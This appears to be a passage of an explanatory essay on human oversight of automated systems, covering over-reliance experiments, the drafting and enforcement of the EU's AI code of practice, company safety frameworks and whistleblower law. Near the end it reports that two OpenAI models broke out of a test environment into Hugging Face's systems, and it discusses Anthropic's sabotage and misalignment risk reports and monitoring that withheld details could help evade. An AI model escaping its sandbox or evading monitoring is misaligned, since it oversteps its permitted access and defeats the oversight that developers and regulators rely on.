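*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents often stop to ask for permission, and after enough requests users stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper also cites research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed the automated tests.

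This is a position paper with no new experiment, and part of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. It makes a good case that people approve too easily, but a weaker one that their skills decline over the years. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often faster than anyone can follow. That is a real difference, but only studies that follow the same overseers for years could settle whether people will adapt.

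Experiments support the more immediate concern. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and its wrong advice affected their judgements. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before they said yes. Experts were better than novices at telling cases apart, but their threshold shifted just as much.

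Overseers who design their own screen might leave out the feature that would help most, because they may dislike it. One remedy for over-reliance is to make users record their own judgement before they see the AI's, but Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Overseers will not always choose comfort, though. Some of the graders added reminders to take breaks, and one group preferred to postpone corrections so that its members would not slip back into grading.

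A framework by Gaube and colleagues helps to separate what overseers can contribute from what they cannot. It covers whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, whether they are able to intervene, and whether a workable intervention exists. A nurse can easily say that an alert arrives without the patient's latest blood results, or that nobody has time to respond to it at the end of a shift. But nurses cannot tell from experience how often they overlook a warning sign, because they may never learn of the ones they missed.

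The framework came out of a research seminar in 2025 and is also untested as a way to reduce harm. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template helped them see that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They found that filling it in properly takes people who work directly with the system, and they suggest using it in participatory workshops. This work is good evidence that the template helps with planning, but it doesn't independently support the workshop studies, since two researchers, Markus Langer and Anna Maria Feit, worked on all three projects.

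### Letting people adjust an algorithm

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 compares review rules, thresholds or alerts chosen by users with those chosen by designers. The closest experiments test a narrower kind of control, in which people can adjust an algorithm's output.

The best-known experiments on letting people adjust a model's predictions are in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). Participants predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to accept its predictions unchanged, while others could change half of them or adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. People who could make changes were much more likely to choose the model.

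In a second experiment, participants could adjust each prediction by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. The size of the limit made no detectable difference to how many chose the model, so people apparently wanted some control but did not need much.

Two later experiments used a similar design. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) had people predict hourly bike rentals. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the maths test again, but let people choose between the model and another person whose predictions were equally accurate.

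| Experiment | Participants | Chose the algorithm when they could not adjust it | Chose it when they could | Accuracy when they could adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | 288 | 32% | 73–76% | Better |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | 816 | 47% | 68–71% | Better |
| Sele and Chugunova | 292 | 66% | 73% | Slightly worse |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 280 | 51% | 74% | Better |

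The results for accuracy differ because the experiments gave people different alternatives to using the algorithm. In three of them, people who rejected the algorithm had to guess without seeing its predictions, and they guessed badly. Control improved accuracy because it led more people to use the algorithm, not because it helped them correct it. Among Bohlen and colleagues' participants, the average error fell from 128 bikes to 110 when people could adjust the model by up to 50 bikes, and to 100 when they could adjust it freely. The model's average error without any adjustment was about 80 bikes.

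Sele and Chugunova removed that advantage by making both sources equally good, so their experiment is a better test of oversight. The average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, when people could adjust the predictions. More worryingly, participants adjusted 64% of the more accurate predictions but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, and they made smaller changes when they adjusted very bad predictions.

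These participants had only the information the model had, so a large error probably looked much like a small one. Operators often know more, as Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, did when he could see the patient's dialysis catheter. Even without extra information, 68 participants in the bike study beat the model, and all but one of them had access to its predictions.

Sele and Chugunova also came close to testing whether choice makes people more careful. They sometimes gave participants the source they had not chosen, and those who got their preferred source were no better at correcting it. Choosing between two sources is much less than helping write the rules, but the result does not support the idea that people check a system better because they picked it.

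Giving people control over a system can even make them trust it more than they should. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could modify the algorithm were more satisfied and more likely to believe that it was superior, although everyone had the same algorithm. A company could therefore get staff to accept a poor tool by letting them adjust minor settings.

The bike study also suggests that the explanations the graders asked for may not help. Showing people how the model worked did not significantly change how many chose it or how accurate they were. The explanation was a set of charts that people saw once, before making any predictions, so a better one might do more.

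### Planting errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend hiding known errors in an AI system's output and counting how many the overseer catches. Hospitals could test AI protocols this way in simulated shifts, and researchers could use the same method to compare a screen designed by graders with one designed by specialists. Some graders prefer to look only for undeserved failures, so the planted errors should also include undeserved points. The researchers would also have to count correct grades that people wrongly changed, and repeat the test after several weeks, when the novelty had worn off.

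Employers could also plant errors in everyday work and track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. A German works council could refuse consent. The paper suggests responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Staff would have good reason to get their employer's agreement to this in writing before the first test.

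## AI companies and the European code of practice

The tutors and graders in those workshops were checking a model that somebody else had built. In the European Union, the companies that build the most capable models have their own rules to follow, and they helped draft the details. Operating companies have more to gain from weaker checks than staff do. A nurse who trims a check saves some effort, while a company that trims one may save months of delay and a lot of money, and it can pay lobbyists to argue for the change. If its models do harm, much of that harm will fall on the public. But these companies also know things about their models that a regulator would struggle to find out, as Boeing did about its aircraft.

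### What Article 56 allows

The AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Every provider must document its models and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", which in practice means it is among the most capable, the provider must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act describes these duties briefly and leaves the details to a code of practice. *Article 56* allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to invite all providers to participate in drawing up the code. Formally, the companies are consulted but have no vote. Civil society groups, academics and independent experts "may support the process".

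AI companies have influence over the code because signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can withdraw its signature at any time, and the Commission invites signatories to sign again whenever the text changes. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies. The people drafting the code therefore had a reason to write something companies would sign. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes one civil society representative who said the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures.

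The Commission could threaten in return to impose common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. But the threat would only work if companies believed it, and by early 2025 the Commission was promising to cut red tape. The commissioner in charge said the code would not create "any extra burden".

### Ten months of drafting

Independent experts wrote the code. The AI Office appointed 13 of them to lead four working groups, and chose them partly because they had no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

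The process began on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published drafts in November, December and March. They received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first and 336 on the second. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

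Companies that build models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified these by calling providers the "main addressees" of the code, and planned to make minutes available to everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigated the process with the group LobbyControl, reports that participants never received them. According to its sources, participants in the general meetings had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat, so they reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

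Short deadlines probably widened the gap between large companies and small charities. Participants had from 19 December to 15 January to comment on the second draft, a deadline that is much easier to meet for a company with a large policy department than for a charity where one or two people follow the whole process.

### Following the duties through the drafts

Unequal access does not prove that the code became weaker. Comparing the drafts is a better test, since the chairs explained most of their changes. This table compares the second draft with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

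| Duty | Second draft | Third draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment before release | Required in certain cases, though a company could justify going without | Required for all identified systemic risks from November 2025, unless a comparable model has already proved acceptable | Mixed |
| Research by outsiders after release | Suggested that they could publish 60 days after telling the company | They can normally publish within 30 days, and get free access for non-commercial research | Mostly stronger |
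| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks every company must assess | On a list of risks for potential consideration | Weaker |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay, with records kept for 12 months | Within 2 to 15 days, with records kept for 36 months | Stronger |
| Reassessing a released model | At least every six months | When something important changes | Weaker |
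| Publishing safety documents | Required, with sensitive parts removed | Required only where necessary to assess and reduce risks | Weaker |

Outside assessment was one of the most disputed duties. Some participants wanted it stricter than in the first draft, while others wanted it voluntary. Providers argued there were too few qualified assessors and feared they would end up needing approval before every release. The chairs kept the duty but made clear that a company could disagree with its assessors and did not have to submit their findings before release. In the third draft, they also let companies turn down assessors who would not protect trade secrets.

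A shortage of assessors is a fair reason for a delay, but companies could also use it as an excuse. Under the third draft, a company that fails to find an assessor may still release its model, as long as it counts the missing assessment as extra uncertainty. But the draft defines independence strictly. An assessor must not depend on the company financially or be under its control, which would rule out anyone in the position of Boeing's authorised representatives. The final code still normally requires outside evaluation, with similar exceptions.

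Incident reporting became stricter with little opposition. Participants broadly agreed that reporting mattered, and several asked for records to be kept longer. The AI Act already required companies to report serious incidents, so they had less to gain from resisting.

### The dispute over discrimination

The suspicion of capture is strongest over the list of risks. Every company has to assess the risks on the main list, which by the third draft had four entries: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Companies have to assess other risks only if those risks are reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

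Google and Microsoft both lobbied to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list, and the third draft of the code made that change. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained their lobbying papers and found that the two companies had made the request in identical words.

The chairs said they shortened the list because they wanted to concentrate on risks specific to highly capable models, and because they thought other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, dealt better with the rest. The first reason has some support in the Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities". Weak models discriminate too, so discrimination arguably falls outside the definition. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and a very capable model that millions of people use could discriminate on a scale that a weak one could not.

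The second reason is less convincing. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argues that the Act requires providers to assess all systemic risks, whatever duties other laws place on other parties. In practice, too, a hospital that buys a triage tool built on a general-purpose model can test the tool, but it usually can't examine how the provider trained the model.

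Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on AI also complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a text the lawmakers had agreed on, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The final code still requires every signatory to assess the same four risks, although its process for identifying further risks covers fundamental rights.

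### Was it capture?

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accuse the European Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting process. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory has also raised concerns about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a contract to help roll out Microsoft's Copilot in French companies. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A professor of public management whom the groups consulted said that such ties could be a political problem but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

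Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the general meetings, but it gave those participants little influence if most of them could only send emojis. After the final text appeared, the tech industry association CCIA complained that the code still placed a "disproportionate burden" on providers, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Complaints from both sides don't show that the code is balanced, since an industry association has reason to complain about almost any rule.

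The drafts suggest that companies had considerable influence but did not control the outcome. They won changes on discrimination, regular reassessment and publication, but outside assessment remained. Some of the changes they wanted were sensible. For example, the chairs dropped the six-monthly reassessments to avoid unnecessary work, and repeating every test on an unchanged model may achieve little. But an unchanged model can cause new problems when people find new uses for it, and without scheduled reassessments, much depends on whether companies notice them.

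The chairs mostly attributed changes to "stakeholders" without naming them, so it is hard to trace the companies' influence any further. The missing minutes would have shown which arguments companies made in private and given others a chance to answer them. This was a failure of ordinary procedure that would have been easy to avoid. The AI Office could have talked to companies separately, learned what they knew and still published what they said.

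### Who signed

The Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the code in August 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*), as did OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper, refused to sign.

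Meta's refusal to sign the code shows that the drafters did not give every company what it wanted. It also shows a limit of voluntary codes, since the AI Office has to assess Meta's compliance with the Act separately, without agreed commitments to check against.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

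The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then. A request for information is one of the Office's milder powers, so it is too early to tell whether the Office will use the stronger ones.

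The EU unit that evaluates AI models may have too few staff. It had 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The American office that oversaw Boeing was slightly larger and had only one manufacturer to oversee, but it still missed the danger of MCAS.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much the regulator depends on companies for information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If he is right, either OpenAI did not think it had to report the incident to the AI Office first, or the reporting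 duty failed. The third draft of the code would have given a company at most five days to report a serious cybersecurity incident involving its model.

### Safety rules that companies write for themselves

The code leaves one of the most important decisions to the companies. Under the drafts, each signatory writes its own safety framework, which sorts risks into tiers and states what the company will do when a model reaches each one. The company also decides at which tier a risk becomes unacceptable. The second draft included the goal of making tiers comparable between companies where possible. The chairs removed this goal from the third draft because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers differently.

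This comes close to delegation, because the company decides how much risk to the public is too much and the AI Office can only judge that decision afterwards. If two companies built equally dangerous models, one might have to stop under its own framework while the other carried on.

Companies had started writing such frameworks before the code existed. A letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), cites examples from Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Cohere. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the danger that its models might act against people's intentions, as practice for duties that the policy might impose later. The report, written entirely by Anthropic staff, puts the risk that this would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at very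 low but "not fully negligible".

Anthropic therefore also asked for an outside opinion from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR received an unredacted draft (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In early 2026, it reviewed another Anthropic report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) describes two versions of that report, from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. METR could read Anthropic's argument while the company was still revising it, which a government inspector could not do.

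In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. On 20 October 2026 METR assessed that rating in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

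These reasons matter more than the rating. If the risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Keeping the risk low would then depend more on safeguards and alignment training.

METR had also seen examples withheld from the public version, and they led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, since they could help people evade the monitoring, but that makes it more important for someone independent to read them.

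METR cannot compel Anthropic to share anything or to act on its criticism. A reviewer that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be gentle. METR's October review was still critical, but a company that expected a bad review could choose not to ask for one. The code's requirement for outside assessment is meant to prevent that, so the exceptions to it deserve close attention.

### What staff can do

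The engineers and researchers who build and test these models have little formal say in these rules. Article 56 does not mention employees or unions. Under the third draft, companies should promote a "healthy risk culture", and a few signs of one are listed, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. Surveys help only if managers take the results seriously, unlike the Boeing leaders who saw no significant issue in the 2016 survey of authorised representatives.

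Staff who think their company is taking too much risk can go to the regulator. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. According to the second draft, the directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have a confidential channel for reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, respond within three months, and not dismiss, demote or harass the person who made it. The AI Office has also set up a secure tool that lets people who work with AI providers contact it directly.

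The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, but something can be dangerous without breaching the law, as the faulty sensor at Boeing showed. The third draft of the code dealt with this better by having signatories promise not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks, whether or not the company had broken a rule. The promise also covered companies too small to be subject to the directive's rules on reporting channels. In exchange, the chairs moved the directive's detailed protections out of the commitments and into background text, after some participants worried that restating them could create legal confusion.

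Many of the people who build the most capable models work in California, where a newer law protects some whistleblowers. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees don't need to show that the company broke the law, but they are protected only if their job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers such a danger may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report these dangers internally.

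All these laws do more for someone who is already convinced that something is wrong than for someone who only has a doubt, like the Boeing engineer who asked about the sensor. A person with a doubt would need a routine way to raise it with the regulator without accusing anyone.
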